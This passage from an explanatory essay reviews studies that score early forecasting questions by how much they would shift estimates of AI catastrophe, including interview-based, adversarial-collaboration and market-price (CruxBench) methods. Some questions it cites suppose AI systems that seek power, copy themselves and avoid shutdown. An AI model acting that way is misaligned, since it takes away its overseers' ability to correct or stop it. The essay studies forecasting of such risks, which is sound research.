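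Even that evidence only covers how fast AI passes tests. The specialists were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. The specialists may therefore have done better on AI partly because they are generally optimistic about their own fields.

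### Asking experts for better questions

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to find informative questions. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would significantly change that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria, some due in 2030 and others decades later.

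Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or did not happen. Each question's score was its value of information as a share of the maximum possible, averaged over the forecasters.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). Among later questions, their advantage was larger but not statistically significant. The table lists the best five from each source.

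| From interviews | Score | From platforms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% | Researchers succeed in aligning AI smarter than people | 0.28% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or movement, by 2030 | 3.55% | A machine passes the Turing test in a wager between Kurzweil and Kapor | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
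| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing | 0.13% |

The second platform question comes from one of the best-known bets on AI, between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, about whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation (the Turing test). The answer would resolve about 0.25% of these superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. This shows how little information a famous milestone can provide about a question it wasn't chosen to address.

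The comparison makes the interview method look slightly better than it is, because people forecast popular platform questions out of interest in the answers, and hardly anyone chose those questions as clues to extinction. The top interview question also overlaps with the outcome it should predict, since mass deaths caused by AI are already part of the way to extinction. One forecaster can also greatly change a mean over eight people. If one scored a question at 50% and the other seven at zero, its average would be 6.3%, about the same as the top question's.

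The revenue question is the most useful of the ten for an economic wager. Companies report revenue often, and the question came third even though revenue has no direct connection with extinction. McCaslin and colleagues also found that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and concrete harms made up a larger share of the interview questions than of the platform questions. The experts tended to favour alignment questions, which interested the superforecasters less.

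The method takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, which two bettors could do in an afternoon.

### Two camps that needed different evidence

The eight scorers in that study were mostly sceptics, so their scores can't show whether an answer would bring opponents together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited people from both sides for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, began with a median probability of 25% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, began with a median of 0.1%.

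The sceptics and concerned participants worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Pairs from opposite camps met by video every two weeks, summarised each other's views and looked for early results that would change their minds. The researchers and participants collected about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts. Four topics got a more careful question and about an hour of each person's time.

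For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of a catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers used those answers and the original forecast to calculate the probability of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen. The table gives the median score in each camp, again as a share of the most anyone could learn. All the questions were due to resolve by 2030 except the one on 15% growth, which runs to 2070.

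| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth above 15% in one year | 8.93% | 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| War between major powers | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 0.43% | 1.15% |
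| Technologies that could cause extinction | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| US growth averages above 4% from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Of these questions, only the one about self-copying AI scored above half a per cent in both camps. It asked whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

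The group medians suggest why. If evaluators found the ability, the sceptics would multiply their estimate by ten, but only from 0.1% to 1%, and they gave that finding a 1% chance. The concerned participants gave it a 25% chance and would have been only slightly less worried if it didn't happen. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1% without contradicting themselves, because a higher chance would already put their present estimate above 0.1%.

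The camps also doubted different things. The concerned participants already took the theoretical arguments for danger seriously, and wanted to know whether researchers would solve alignment. The sceptics gave those arguments little weight without a real-world demonstration of the danger, so they cared more about lethal technology and AI systems that had actually misbehaved. News that resolved a worry for one camp could therefore leave the other camp's view unchanged. This suggests that starting beliefs don't fully explain the disagreement, since the camps also disagreed about which evidence matters.

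Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause, since both camps could summarise each other's arguments well. They also agreed that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned participants' median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Results due by 2030 may come too early to distinguish between those forecasts.

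In the last row of the table, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that US growth would average more than 4%, and the median sceptic gave 10%. That gap left enough room to agree on odds, but neither would have learned anything about catastrophe from the result. Strong growth would still be informative about a different long-run question, whether AI transforms the economy, but people who want to settle an argument about danger need another bet.

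The first row hides disagreement within the concerned group. If one person held the group's median probabilities, the growth question would score about 0.5%, far below the median member's score of 8.93%. The gap probably arises because individuals would react strongly but in different directions. One member said that a year of 15% growth would lower his estimate, because it would mean humanity had survived the arrival of very powerful AI. Someone else might see the same year as proof that AI had become dangerous.

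A pair of bettors may do better than these medians by looking for a question that suits them both. The median participant's best question scored 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. For someone whose estimate is 25%, a score of about 5% corresponds to an event with a 20% chance of happening that would lower the estimate to 6% if it happened and raise it to 30% if it didn't. Some of that advantage is luck, because the highest of more than 30 quick guesses tends to be an overestimate.

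### Scoring questions with market prices

All those scores depend on people predicting their own reactions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how far market prices moved when early questions were settled. The study took 293 Polymarket questions whose outcomes were known by March 2026 and asked eight language models to write an early question for each. A model saw up to ten news articles and had to write a question that would be settled within a window of about 30 days.

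Another model then looked up the answer and when it became known. People who checked a sample agreed with the model 93% of the time. Dai and colleagues compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the answer became known with the average in the 24 hours after, and converted the difference into bits. They couldn't calculate the value of any single early question, because only one of its possible answers comes true. Averaging over many questions avoids this problem, because the average includes likely and unlikely answers roughly as often as they occur.

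However, prices also move when traders respond to other news, and a large order can shift a thin market for a day. The measure of change is never negative, so even a question unrelated to the market would earn a positive score. Dai and colleagues therefore calculated what a question would score if its answer arrived at a random hour in the window. Without this baseline, every model would have looked informative. It serves the same purpose as the ordinary growth of a share index in a bet on AI.

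| | Average score in bits | Equivalent move from a price of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Random timing | 0.007 | 5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 7 points |
| Five other models | 0.009 to 0.012 | 6 points |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 21 points |

Only the three named models scored significantly above random timing, and Dai and colleagues didn't correct for having tested eight. The best model got about 7% of the way from random timing to the best moment in hindsight. Nobody could get all the way, since some of the largest moves came from unforeseeable events. The models were also several months old by the time the results came out. Scores closely tracked general ability, so the newest models would probably do better.

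The wording of a question often mattered more than its subject. One market asked whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When the police arrested two people on 25 October, the market's price rose from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, so DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

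Among pairs of very similar questions that both included a number, 84% used different thresholds and 24% ended with opposite answers. If a bettor picks the right event but waits for its official confirmation, everyone may have already changed their mind by the time the bet pays.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether the questions improved forecasts. They gave three other models the same news articles, along with an early question and its eventual answer, and asked them to forecast the market's outcome. Claude's questions reduced the average squared error (the Brier score) from 0.198 to 0.176, and questions from all eight models reduced it at least slightly. These results show how much the answers would help someone who had them in advance, which no real forecaster would.

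GPT-5.4's questions moved the market nearly as much as the other leading models' questions did but helped the forecasters much less. Many of its high-scoring questions were about public announcements and statements of intent rather than actions. Traders reacted to the statements, which turned out to be weaker evidence about the outcome. The same could happen in a wager on AI if the early endpoint is a company's announcement that it has reached AGI, because many people would change their forecasts that week with little reason to.

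The experiment covers questions that markets settle within months, so it can't show how well anyone picks early evidence about 2045. A price change around an event may also have other causes. Still, the result is discouraging, because even with a short wait, a liquid market and fresh news, the best questions beat random timing by only 0.009 bits.

### What people say and what moves them

Forecasters can be quite wrong about how they would react to an event. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, participants considered "escalating warning shots", meaning two AI disasters of which the second kills more people. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the chance of a catastrophe at 37% if these disasters occurred. When the researchers worded the question more carefully and allowed about an hour, the median was 17%, below the 23% for a world without the disasters. Although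 the wording had changed as well as the time, the disasters now lowered the forecast instead of raising it.

In the interview study, too, experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems cut large numbers of people off from money or voting. When a reader asked why a warning wouldn't make society more careful, the Forecasting Research Institute answered that only four to six experts had considered each question, and that they may have expected society to respond weakly to that kind of harm. Bettors who write down what they will believe after each possible result should probably do it twice, some days apart.

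There is less evidence about what changes people's minds. During the eight weeks of the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap narrowed by five percentage points, about four times the narrowing expected by 2030 from the best early question. The comparison is slightly unfair because the expected change also averages in cases where the gap widens. Still, none of the scored questions had been settled, and most of the movement seems to have had little to do with the debate.

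Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said that, just after GPT-4 came out, politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Yet the same camp gave a question about AI regulation by 2030 a median score of only 0.44%. People may be better at imagining dramatic events than gradual changes in attitudes, or they may have already accounted for the surprise by the time they scored the question.

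In 2023 the study's median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 20%. AI has now solved many famous ones. By the participants' own figures, this should have left the risk estimates at 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, almost where they finished the study. If they have moved much further, they misjudged how the result would affect their views. McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar check for their own questions, which start to resolve in 2030.

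Regular panels could provide an answer sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public on AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects. To learn whether an early result matters, researchers would need to ask each panel member beforehand how it would change their long-run forecast, then ask for that forecast again afterwards. They would also need to know how much forecasts change in an ordinary month, for the same reason that CruxBench needs random timing.

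The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. If a panel's questions are mostly about test scores, dozens could resolve while its members' growth forecasts stay as far apart as before. Questions about output, hiring and prices in the first firms to hand most of their work to AI would take longer to settle, but they would bear on what the members disagree about.
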